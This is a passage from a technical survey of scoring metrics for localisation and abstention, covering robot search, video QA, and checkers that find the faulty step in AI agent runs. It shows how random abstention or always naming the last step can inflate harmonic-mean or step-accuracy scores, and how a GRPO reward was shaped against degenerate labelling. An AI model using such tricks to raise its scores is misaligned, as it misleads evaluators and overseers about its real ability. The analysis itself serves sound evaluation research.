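| Harmonic mean | 2ab / (a + b) | 0.674 | 0.563 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | ab | 0.455 | 0.380 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so the two always rank systems in the same order. The harmonic mean is balanced accuracy minus a penalty for unequal rates:

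harmonic mean = BA − (a − b)² / (4 × BA)

Under these formulas, a system that never answers no longer outscores a good locator. However, the relative weight they give to each kind of error changes from system to system. Under the harmonic mean, a small gain in specificity is worth (a/b)² times an equal gain in located TPR. That factor is 5.6 for the system at (0.95, 0.40) and 0.18 for one at (0.40, 0.95), even though the errors do the same harm to users in both cases. Under the geometric mean, the factor is a/b, which is less extreme. Valmadre and colleagues chose the geometric mean for the OxUvA tracking benchmark because it treats equal *relative* improvements alike, so raising either rate by a tenth of its value has the same effect.

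The robot-search results show what the penalty can do. Caption/SAM3 narrowly wins on balanced accuracy, but Caption/LLM+SAM3 wins on the harmonic mean, 77.9% to 75.5%, because its recall and specificity are almost equal. Paul and colleagues justify the harmonic mean by pointing out that a robot has to travel to the place it names, so false confidence wastes effort. Yet here the harmonic mean favours the system with more false answers, because it penalises an excess of specificity just as it penalises a lack of it. If wasted trips are the concern, a larger weight on specificity would express it directly. (The inconsistencies in the published specificities mean that neither order is certain.)

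### Giving credit for answers withheld at random

The zeros create a practical difficulty. Seven of the ten trackers in the OxUvA study never reported an absence, so all seven would have had a geometric mean of zero and nobody could have ranked them. Valmadre and colleagues therefore imagined changing each "present" report to "absent" at random with probability p. This lowers the located TPR to (1 − p)a and raises the specificity to (1 − p)b + p. Their score, *MaxGM*, is the best geometric mean that any p can give:

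MaxGM = max over p of √( (1 − p)a × ((1 − p)b + p) )

Random changes help only if the specificity is below one half. In that case the best p raises the specificity to one half, and MaxGM simplifies to ½ √(a / FPR). For a tracker that always answers, the FPR is 1 and the located TPR a is its hit rate r, so MaxGM is √r / 2. *Learning regression and verification networks for long-term visual tracking* (2018) reports figures that fit this. MDNet has a hit rate of 0.472 and a MaxGM of 0.343, and SiamFC has a hit rate of 0.391 and a MaxGM of 0.313.

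The next table adds results from *Siam R-CNN* (2019), a paper on a later tracker of the same name. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the two rates. All figures are percentages.

| Tracker | Located TPR | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | MaxGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siam R-CNN | 70.1 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| TLD | 20.8 | 89.5 | 55.2 | 43.1 |
| Regression and verification networks | 60.9 | 48.5 | 54.7 | 54.4 |
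| SiamFC+R | 42.7 | 48.1 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| DaSiam_LT | 68.9 | 0 | 34.5 | 41.5 |
| MDNet | 47.2 | 0 | 23.6 | 34.3 |

TLD finds only a fifth of the objects, but balanced accuracy ranks it second, just ahead of a tracker that finds three times as many. MaxGM drops TLD to fourth, which is reasonable for anyone who mainly wants a tracker to follow things. However, it also restores much of the reward for always answering. DaSiam_LT never reports an absence, but MaxGM credits it with a mixture of answers and reported absences that it never produced. It therefore scores within two points of TLD, which recognises nine absences in ten.

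### How much random silence can earn

A developer can do in practice what MaxGM does on paper. Take a locator that always answers and has a hit rate of r, and let it return nothing on a random share p of inputs, without looking at them. Its located TPR becomes r(1 − p) and its specificity becomes p. The harmonic mean of the two is

2r(1 − p)p / (r(1 − p) + p)

This is largest when 1/p + 1/(r(1 − p)) is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)/p = 1/√r, so the best share to leave empty is p = √r / (1 + √r). Substituting this back gives the ceiling:

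best harmonic mean = 2r / (1 + √r)²

The product is r(1 − p)p, which is largest at p = ½, where it equals r/4. The best geometric mean is the square root of that, √r / 2.

| Hit rate r | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.268 | 0.289 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 | 0.446 | 0.447 | 0.200 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

A locator that never abstains has a harmonic mean of zero, but withholding some of its answers at random can raise that to nearly one half. In the robot-search data, CLIP/Top-1 cannot abstain and has a harmonic mean of zero. Withholding about 47% of its answers at random would raise that to about 45%, roughly three times the 15.6% of CLIP/LLM, which is meant to recognise absent objects.

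Pair accuracy has the same maximum as the product, r/4, if the locator abstains at random and independently on the two queries. Under balanced accuracy, the locator scores highest by never answering, while under the other formulas it scores highest by answering some queries and abstaining on the rest.

One can check whether a system recognises absence by comparing how often it returns an empty answer on inputs with and without the target. A system that recognises absence returns empty answers more often when the target is absent, while one that abstains at random returns them at the same rate on both.

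### A video test that rewards frequent abstention

*RevisitQA* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmonic mean to score answers to questions about short videos. In each video, the camera repeatedly leaves and returns to the same workspace, and things may change while it is pointed elsewhere. Each of the 2,577 questions has three possible answers and a fourth option for saying that the video so far does not show enough to answer. This fourth option is correct for 675 questions. Abstention in this question-answering task means "I cannot tell", but the arithmetic is the same.

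The chance level in *RevisitQA* confirms the formula for the ceiling. A program that guesses among three answers has r = 1/3, so its best harmonic mean is (2/3) / (1 + 0.577)² = 26.8%. It reaches this by abstaining on 36.6% of questions, which makes it right on 21.1% of the answerable ones. Zhong and colleagues report the same figures.

They tested 22 models, and several scored below this level, including InternVL3.5-8B at 14.6%. It answered 66.0% of the answerable questions correctly, three times as many as the guessing program, but scored badly because it abstained on only 8.7% of the unanswerable ones. The objection that a capable system can score below a trivial one therefore applies to the harmonic mean as well as to balanced accuracy, although the trivial strategy is now a mixture of guessing and abstaining.

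The order of the models by harmonic mean was almost unrelated to their order by accuracy on answerable questions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06. Between the harmonic mean and the rate of correct abstention it was 0.73. In this test the harmonic mean mostly measured how readily a model abstains. Two models show the consequence:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
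|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct (%) | 32.5 | 65.5 |
| Answerable: abstained (%) | 32.0 | 2.0 |
| Unanswerable: abstained (%) | 47.5 | 19.1 |
| Harmonic mean (%) | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| Balanced accuracy, calculated (%) | 40.0 | 42.3 |

Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answers twice as many answerable questions as the smaller model. It also separates the two kinds of question slightly better, with abstention rates that differ by 17.1 points, compared with 15.5 for the smaller model. But its harmonic mean is more than 9 points lower because it rarely abstains.

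Random abstention could reverse that result. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rates give a harmonic mean of about 30%. The published 26.8% is lower because it averages the harmonic means of seven subsets. If the model randomly replaced 35% of its answers with abstentions, it would answer about 43% of answerable questions correctly and abstain on about 47% of unanswerable ones. Its harmonic mean would rise to about 45% without any improvement in its understanding of the videos.

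Models that behave very differently can also have nearly the same harmonic mean, as GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (50.7%) and Qwen3.5-4B (50.0%) do. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is right on 42.2% of answerable questions and abstains on 72.1% of unanswerable ones, while Qwen3.5-4B is right on 67.7% and abstains on 40.6%. On one subset of simulated rooms, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking came first by abstaining on every unanswerable question and on 51.2% of the answerable ones. Zhong and colleagues call this blanket abstention and report wrong abstentions separately.

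### The product as a training reward

The choice of formula matters more when a model trains on the score. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Scout, a small model that reads the record of an AI agent's work and labels each step correct or incorrect. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same input, and needed a reward for each attempt.

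Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels as correct, and R_i the share of faulty steps that it labels as faulty. A reward given only when every label is right provides almost no signal on long runs, because a single wrong label forfeits it. The mean of R_c and R_i is balanced accuracy applied to steps. It gives 0.5 to a model that labels every step as correct, and Rahman and colleagues argue that this strategy is hard to beat because most steps are correct. They call it over-flagging, although such a model flags no steps as faulty. They therefore used the product R_c × R_i, which is zero when a model labels every step the same way.

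Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, earning 0.5 for labelling every step as correct doesn't by itself encourage that answer, but the penalty for a wrong guess can. Suppose a run has 20 correct steps and one faulty one. Under the mean, labelling every step as correct earns 0.5, while missing the faulty step and wrongly flagging a correct one earns (0.95 + 0)/2 = 0.475. If no attempt in the group finds the faulty step, training favours the attempts that flagged nothing. Under the product, both attempts earn zero, so an unsuccessful search isn't penalised.

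The product has the opposite problem, because if all of the attempts earn zero there is no signal at all. With only four attempts per run, this could happen often early in training. Rahman and colleagues therefore added a term for judging correctly whether the run contains any mistake:

- On a run with a mistake, the reward is 0.7 × R_c × R_i, plus 0.3 for the right overall verdict.
- On a run without one, it is 0.7 if every step is labelled correct, plus 0.3 for the right overall verdict.

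These extra terms also limit random flagging. Labelling half of the steps faulty at random gives a product of about 0.25 on a run with a mistake, so the full reward is about 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.475. On a run without a mistake, random flagging earns 0, while labelling every step correct earns 1. A model that cannot locate the mistake would therefore gain from random flagging only if it assigned a probability above about two thirds to the run containing one. The product alone would reward random flagging on every run that contains a mistake.

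### A product that random silence cannot raise

The main score in *SAM 3* (2025), the paper on the segmentation model that the robot used, is also a product, but its second factor differs. The task is to outline every object that fits a short phrase, and the phrase may fit nothing in the image. The score, cgF1, multiplies two parts:

cgF1 = 100 × (F1 on target-present inputs) × MCC

The F1 measures how well the model outlines objects that are there. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how closely its yes-or-no answers about presence follow the truth, on a scale from −1 to 1. If s is the share of all inputs on which the system reports a target, then

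MCC = (detection TPR − FPR) × √( π(1 − π) / (s(1 − s)) )

If a system decides at random whether to answer, its detection TPR and FPR are equal on average, so its MCC is about zero and so is the whole score. A system that always answers or never answers also scores zero, because the MCC formula would divide by zero and the usual convention is to set the MCC to zero in that case.

The system in the five-outcome table has an MCC of 0.54. On target-present inputs, it gave 70 right locations and 18 wrong ones, and failed to locate 30 targets, so its F1 is 0.745. These two scores give a cgF1 of about 41.

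On COCO, LLMDet and SAM 3 have almost the same average precision for boxes, 55.6 and 56.4. On SA-Co/Gold, the paper's new benchmark, their cgF1 scores for boxes are 6.8 and 55.7. Absent phrases, which match nothing in the image, can't explain the whole difference. Average precision depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, without a fixed confidence threshold, whereas cgF1 counts only predictions with confidence above 0.5. SA-Co/Gold also covers many more kinds of object than COCO. But SAM 3's developers did train it on difficult absent phrases.

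However, the MCC depends on prevalence. If the share of target-present inputs fell from 50% to 5% while the system in the five-outcome table kept the same rates, its MCC would fall from 0.54 to 0.24 and its cgF1 from about 41 to about 18. Scores from test sets with different shares of target-present inputs are therefore not comparable. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* advises against the MCC and prefers an expected cost with weights chosen for the task.

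## Finding the faulty step in reasoning and in agent runs

In error-finding tasks, a checker reads a written solution or the record of an AI agent's run (the series of actions it took to carry out a task) and names the first step that went wrong. If the solution or run has no mistakes, the right answer is "no error".

Such checkers matter for overseeing AI because models now produce more work than people can read. In the coding runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, agents took about 30 steps on average and up to 200. Developers want checkers to debug agents, pick the best of several attempts and reward good steps in training. When Rahman and colleagues used their small model Scout to choose among an agent's attempts, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. A checker that flags a faulty step in everything it reads is useless on sound work, because an engineer who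 follows it will rewrite correct steps and a training process that relies on it will penalise them.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an example in which testing only on faulty runs would favour the wrong checker. The runs come from a simulated customer-support desk, where a script follows the correct procedure in six steps. Mohammadi created 300 faulty runs by changing one step in each, for example by issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, and added 100 clean runs. Two small language models then checked every step.

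Llama 3.1 8B named the right step in 74.0% of the faulty runs and Qwen2.5 14B in 72.3%, so the two look nearly equal on those runs. But the 8B model also flagged all 100 clean runs, while the 14B model flagged none. Averaging each model's accuracy on faulty and clean runs gives a balanced accuracy of 37% for the 8B model and 86% for the 14B model.

A model may flag many faults without being able to detect them. Mohammadi also gave the 14B model only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply identical to that of the clean run, so the model had no evidence of them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on clean runs from the rate on faulty runs. This difference is Youden's J measured on matched pairs,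 and it is zero here.

### Benchmarks made only of failures

Research on failure attribution usually starts from failed runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task formally. A run has n steps and a wrong final answer, and annotators have marked the earliest step whose error caused the failure. The checker must return a step number from 1 to n, so it cannot answer "no error".

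*Step accuracy* is the share of runs for which the checker returns the marked step. *Agent accuracy*, used when several agents work together, is the share for which the returned step belongs to the right agent, even if it is not the marked step. Agent accuracy is easier to score well on because one agent may act many times in a run.

Who&When, an early benchmark of this kind, has 184 failed runs, 126 from algorithm-generated teams of agents and 58 from hand-crafted ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares the first results on Who&When with the best published since. Step accuracy has risen from 25.5% to 51.6% on the algorithm-generated part and from 8.8% to about 28% on the hand-crafted part. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced a method that had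 the best step accuracy on both parts in the paper's own comparison, but every method tested still had step accuracy well below its agent accuracy.

General-purpose models also miss many of these errors. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on the 126 algorithm-generated runs. GPT-5.5 named the marked step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for a random choice. In separate repeated tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%.

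The task may be difficult partly because Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer could not reliably find the responsible step from such a record in at least 21% of its cases. "I cannot tell" would be a reasonable answer in these cases, but step accuracy counts it as wrong.

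Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, which includes the missing inputs and lets a checker re-run the system from any step. They collected 380 runs and kept the 220 that failed. The best method, which re-runs the system to test possible faults, reached 66.7% agent accuracy and 33.3% step accuracy when given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, it reached 60.6% and 27.6%. The other 160 runs could have supplied target-absent inputs, but someone would first have had to check them for mistakes that the agent later corrected.

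Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, because the failure built up gradually. Since not every failed run has a faulty step to find, a score on failed runs alone is not a fair conditional measure.

Naagarajan and Streif checked this on failed runs from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. For each run, their program looked for the earliest action after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such an action. In the rest, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable. A benchmark that requires a step number for these runs can only assign one by convention.

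### Benchmarks that allow the answer "no error"

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark that includes cases with no error. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, all written by language models. A checker must return the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if every step is correct. Only the first error counts because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong premise, which makes it hard to say whether they are wrong.

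Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same answer, and discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five annotators did. The benchmark therefore leaves out many cases in which experts disagree about where, or whether, a solution goes wrong.

The benchmark began with equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but many of those with the right answer contained a faulty step. The share was 3.5% for school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad problems, so a right answer to a hard problem is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. The finished benchmark has 2,221 solutions with a faulty step and 1,179 without one.

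Traverse, by Rahman and colleagues, applies the same idea to long agent runs. It has 1,423 runs in software engineering, terminal use and science. Of these, 885 contain a mistake and 538 have none, which is nearly the same mix as ProcessBench. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

| Benchmark | With an error | Clean | "No error" allowed | Main score |
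|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 0 | No | Agent and step accuracy |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 0 | No | Agent and step accuracy |
| ProcessBench | 2,221 | 1,179 | Yes | Harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and clean solutions |
| Traverse | 885 | 538 | Yes | Step accuracy on faulty runs, and F1 for detection on all runs |

Some checkers use a threshold to decide when to answer "no error". A *process reward model* scores each step by how likely it is to be sound. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) selects the first step that scores below 0.5 and treats the solution as correct if no step does. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar benchmark for logic and science, sets the threshold to the value that works best on a separate set of examples.

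Such a checker is more likely to reject a clean input when it is long, because each step is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of each other. Clean solutions to competition problems in one part of ProcessBench average six steps, and the checker would pass 0.98⁶, or 89%, of clean solutions of that length. It would pass only 57% of clean runs of 28 steps, the average in Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering data.

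*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that recognising clean solutions on ProcessBench is generally easier than finding errors. Recent results on the school problems fit this. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced PRO, a method that checks each step against the steps before it and the one after it. In its strongest result, PRO with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 located the first error in 80.7% of 207 faulty solutions and passed 95.3% of 193 clean ones.

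PRO's results on medical reasoning show why it helps to look at the two rates separately. With Qwen2.5-32B, a single reading of the whole text located 17.8% of the errors and passed 98.7% of the clean texts. PRO located 40.0% and passed 71.1%. The harmonic mean rose from 30% to 51%, but balanced accuracy fell from 58% to 56%, because PRO lost more on clean texts than it gained on errors. Across the four models that Wang and colleagues tested, PRO raised the harmonic mean every time but balanced accuracy only twice. Whether PRO is an improvement in medicine depends on how much harm false alarms do.

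### What the judges in Traverse get wrong

Rahman and colleagues asked six large language models to find the first mistake in the Traverse runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in software engineering, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest in terminal use, at 32.3%. GPT-5.5 located 63.2% of the mistakes in the science runs, which are much shorter, at about 10 steps. Models often came close to the right step. GPT-5.5, for example, was within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of the faulty software-engineering runs, but hit the exact step in only 21.9%. On a held-out set, Scout, which was trained on such runs, located mistakes better than these models did.

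Step accuracy uses only the faulty runs, but we can calculate how many clean runs each judge flagged from the published precision and recall for detection. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 97 of the 306 faulty software-engineering runs. Its precision was 66.0%, so it must have flagged 147 runs in all, including 50 of the 294 clean ones. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

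| Judge | First mistake located (%) | Faulty runs flagged (%) | Clean runs flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy, located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 70.6 | 48.3 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 82.0 | 54.8 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1 | 62.1 | 34.4 | 38.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 31.7 | 17.0 | 45.1 |

GPT-5.5 flagged more than half of the clean runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than two thirds of the faulty ones. All four judges have a balanced accuracy below 50%, which is what a checker that never flags anything would score. Their balanced accuracy on detection alone is somewhat better, between 57% and 64%.

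The direction of a model's errors can change from one task to another. On the terminal runs, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 92% of the faulty runs and about half of the clean ones.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that mistakes are much easier to detect in terminal use, where the best detection F1 is 88%, than in software engineering, where it is 70%. Most of that gap could come from the share of runs that are faulty, which is 75% in terminal use and 51% in software engineering. A checker that flags every run would have an F1 of 85.7% in terminal use and 67.5% in software engineering. Only one of the six judges beat this baseline in software engineering, and none beat it by more than 3 points in terminal use.

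In practice, most of the work a checker reads may contain no mistakes. If only 5% of software-engineering runs contained a mistake and the rates in the table stayed the same, about 7% of the runs GPT-5.5 flagged would be faulty, and it would identify the right step in about 2% of the runs it flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag far fewer runs, but it would also identify the right step in only about 2% of those it flagged.

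### The right sentence and the wrong verdict

A checker can point to the right place without correctly judging whether anything is wrong there. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) used pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence. In one pair, the faulty note names the wrong bacterium and the other names the right one. Each of 15 models read one note at a time, quoted its evidence and judged whether the note contained an error.

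The most common failure was to call both notes in a pair faulty. Even when the models did this, they had usually found the relevant sentence. On one English test set with 286 pairs, the evidence they quoted from the faulty note overlapped with the erroneous sentence in an average of 70% of these failed pairs. In 38%, they also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note, even though that sentence was true.

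A test on faulty notes alone would count many of these quotations as correctly locating the error, but a note's diagnosis or bacterium is an obvious thing to quote whether or not it is wrong. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that this may explain part of the overlap. They compare the models with picking a sentence at random, which would be right 12.6% of the time on this test set. A rule that always quoted the diagnosis might do much better than that.

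Their main measure, the *Both-Correct Rate*, is a detection-only version of pair accuracy, in which the model must flag the faulty note and pass the correct one. Flipping a coin for each note gives 25%, and 13 of the 15 models scored below that on average. This sounds worse than it is. On matched pairs,

balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + share of pairs both right − share of pairs both wrong)

and the coin gets as many pairs entirely wrong as entirely right. A model that gives both notes the same answer has a Both-Correct Rate of 0, yet its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as the coin's. MedGemma 27B has a Both-Correct Rate of 23.1%, slightly below the coin's, but its sensitivity of 61.2% and specificity of 56.0% imply that it got only about 6% of pairs entirely wrong. It can therefore tell the notes apart better than chance, though not well.

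F1 is much more misleading on these notes. On the English test set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest Both-Correct Rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. Averaged over all test sets, one of them, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94.2% of faulty notes and 92.8% of correct ones. Most of the models were small enough for a hospital to run itself. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, did better, with a Both-Correct Rate of 42.3% and a balanced accuracy of 69%.

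In physics the gap is reversed, and models judge whether a solution contains an error more accurately than they locate the error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three frontier models solve 79 difficult physics questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had no errors and 107 contained an error, including 24 that still reached the right answer. Eight models, including one of the three solvers, then read the solutions without the reference answers and reported whether there was an error and where it first occurred.

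Their mean balanced accuracy for detection was 63.7%, but they flagged the error and named the right step in only 26.1% of the faulty solutions. They named a step that was too early in 14.7% and one that was too late in 20.9%, and they reported no error or gave no location in the remaining 38.3%. Their mean specificity was 65.5%, so their located balanced accuracy averages about 46%, again below the score of a checker that never flags anything.

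The checkers included in the average performed very differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97.2% of the faulty solutions, the highest share of the eight, but also 92.2% of the clean ones. Claude Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of the faulty solutions and 3.9% of the clean ones, which gave it the best balanced accuracy for detection, 84.4%.

Uncertain labels explain some of the poor localisation. Physicists annotated most of the solutions, and two language models annotated all of them through a structured debate. When both annotations identified a faulty step, they matched only 51.4% of the time. On the 19 faulty solutions where both annotations agreed with the final label, the eight checkers located 38.2% of the errors. That is better than 26.1%, but the checkers failed to locate most errors even where the label is least in doubt.

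### Always naming the last step

A checker can also score well on faulty runs by exploiting the position where the labeled error usually falls. Naagarajan and Streif tested the rule of always choosing the last step, regardless of what the run contains. This was correct for 96% of 110 failed retail runs from τ-bench, and for 88% and 67% of the runs in two airline sets.

The rule works because of the labelling convention. Most of these agents gave up early, and the label usually marks the point where they gave up, at or near the end of the run. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only the failures with a step that their replay had confirmed, the best fixed-position rule fell almost to random choice.

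A checker that reads the run can seem worse than such a rule. Mistral-Small-24B scored 41% on the airline runs where the rule scored 88%, because it tended to look for an earlier cause. It scored 85% after Naagarajan and Streif told it that the point of giving up counts as the decisive step, so much of its apparent failure came from using a different definition. Benchmarks also differ in how they define the faulty step. TraceElephant assigns the fault to a later agent that should have caught a mistake and didn't, while Traverse marks the mistake itself.

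To correct for position, Naagarajan and Streif propose the *positional lift*:

L = step accuracy − accuracy of the best fixed-position rule

The candidate rules always name the first, the middle or the last step. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, so its score isn't inflated by choosing and scoring it on the same data. A checker that only follows position has a lift of about zero. On the retail runs, a method that reads the agent's internal activations had a step accuracy of 12% and a lift of −85 points.

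Some results remain after the correction. On the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, so the best published method has a lift of about 36 points. On the hand-crafted part, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time, which is more than the 8.8% reported in the benchmark's original paper. In ProcessBench, always naming the same position is hardly better than choosing at random. Naagarajan and Streif compared 30 pairs of methods and baselines. Only six showed a clear gain after correction for multiple testing, and all six were language models judging ProcessBench solutions.

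Positional lift still doesn't measure performance on clean runs, because both of its terms use only runs with a marked step. On ProcessBench, it uses the 2,221 faulty solutions and leaves out the 1,179 clean ones. A checker with a step accuracy of 45% and a lift of 29 points would have the same figures whether it flagged none of the clean runs or all of them.

Adding clean runs does not remove the positional shortcut either. Suppose a checker detects every failed retail run without false alarms but cannot identify the faulty step, so it always names the last one. Its located true positive rate is 96% and its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 98%. A fair baseline for such a benchmark is the checker's own detection rate multiplied by the accuracy of the best fixed position on the faulty runs it flags. If the checker flags 80% of faulty runs and the best fixed position is right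 in 50% of those, the checker should have to locate more than 40% of the errors to get credit for finding them.

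## Metrics that follow confidence: ROC and risk-coverage curves

Balanced accuracy describes a system at one level of caution. Many systems attach a confidence score to each location, and a developer can make such a system more cautious by raising the *threshold*, the lowest confidence at which it returns an answer. Each threshold gives a different located TPR and FPR, and so its own balanced accuracy. Plotting the results for all thresholds shows how informative the confidence scores are, regardless of which threshold the developer chose.

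Some of these curves compare target-present inputs with target-absent ones, while others compare right answers with wrong ones. An invented example shows the difference. A system looks for a requested button on five screens, picks the likeliest place on each and gives its confidence:

| Screen | Confidence | Button | Chosen place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Present | Right |
| B | 0.8 | Present | Wrong |
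| C | 0.6 | Absent | Wrong |
| D | 0.5 | Present | Right |
| E | 0.2 | Absent | Wrong |

### Target-present against target-absent inputs

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the detection-only true positive rate (TPR) against the FPR as the threshold falls. The next table shows it for the five screens, with the located TPR in the last column.

| Threshold | Screens answered | FPR | Detection TPR | Located TPR |
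|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | A | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | A, B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | A, B, C | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | A, B, C, D | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | All | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The ROC curve ends in the top right corner because a system that answers everything has a detection TPR and an FPR of 1. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen target-present input has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen target-absent one. The five screens form six such pairs, and the target-present screen has the higher confidence in five of them, so the area is 0.83. Confidence scores unrelated to whether the target is present give an area of 0.5.

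On screen B the system would click the wrong place, yet this counts as a success on the ROC curve. *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images* describes the same problem in tests of people who read X-rays. The *localisation ROC* (LROC) curve fixes it by plotting the located TPR against the FPR. For the five screens, this curve ends at a height of 2/3, well short of the corner. Lowering the threshold lets through more answers but can't correct a wrong location, so the curve reaches the corner only if the system locates every target.

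The area under the LROC curve is the share of pairs in which the target-present input has the higher confidence and the right location. Here that is three of the six pairs, or 0.5. Unlike an AUROC of 0.5, this is better than chance. If a system correctly locates a share r of the targets when it answers every input, uninformative confidence gives an LROC area of r/2 and perfect confidence gives r. With r = 2/3, these areas are 0.33 and 0.67, so the example's 0.5 is halfway between them.

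Balanced accuracy at each point on the LROC curve equals one half plus half the point's height above the diagonal. On the five screens, it is 0.67 at a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 and 0.33 when the system answers everything. A system with quite good confidence scores can therefore have poor balanced accuracy if its threshold is badly chosen.

### The best confidence score depends on the curve

A system that scores well on one of these curves may do worse on the other. Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2020), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer for joint signal detection and localization tasks*, describe the best possible confidence score for each curve when an image has at most one target and a fixed list of possible locations. To maximize the LROC area, the system should divide the probability of the most likely location by the probability that the target is absent, whereas to maximize the ROC area it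 should use the total probability over all locations.

Suppose one image has a 60% chance of containing the target, split evenly between two places, and another has a 50% chance, all in one place. For detection, the first image should rank higher. For localisation, the ranking should depend on the chance that the best single location is correct divided by the chance that the target is absent. This ratio is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for the first image and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the second, so the second should rank higher. The same ratio determines when answering improves the expected score under balanced accuracy. A developer who tunes confidence on AUROC alone may therefore end up with a score that is worse at identifying usable locations.

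Converting a published ROC curve into an LROC curve requires strong assumptions. *Measuring detection and localization performance* proposes a model that links the two. The model assumes that an observer's rating and first choice of location both come from the most suspicious finding in the image, that the first choice is correct exactly when that finding is the target, and that a target doesn't change how suspicious everything else looks. The first assumption fails for a system such as SAM 3, which estimates presence separately from location.

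### Forced marks and free marks in radiology

LROC studies of human readers use a kind of forced prediction. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a textbook chapter on medical imaging, explains that the reader rates every image and must mark the most suspicious place on it, even if nothing looks suspicious. Lin and Gifford (2026) still collected data this way in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, with lesions in half of their simulated images. The forced mark does no harm here because the reader can give it a low rating, and the researcher can later treat low-rated marks as empty answers. Forced prediction is misleading when the confidence score is lost or there are no target-absent images.

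An image may also contain several targets. The *free-response ROC* (FROC) method lets the reader make any number of marks, including none. Its curve plots the share of all lesions that the reader has marked against the average number of false marks per image. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of low-dose CT scans, points out that the horizontal axis has no upper limit.

The textbook chapter uses an analogy to show how rewards affect the number of marks an observer makes. The observer is asked to mark the position of a sun that is completely hidden by clouds and could be anywhere in the sky. If each right mark earns a dollar and each wrong one costs a dollar, the observer will probably mark nothing. If wrong marks cost nothing, the observer will fill the sky with marks, and the resulting FROC curve will run far to the right.

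The area under an FROC curve is hard to interpret because the horizontal axis has no upper limit. One reader's curve may stop at 0.2 false marks per image and another's at 5. The CT study therefore used the area under an *alternative FROC* curve, which counts only the highest-rated false mark on each image. Its horizontal axis is the share of images with a false mark, so it stops at 1.

### Right answers against wrong ones

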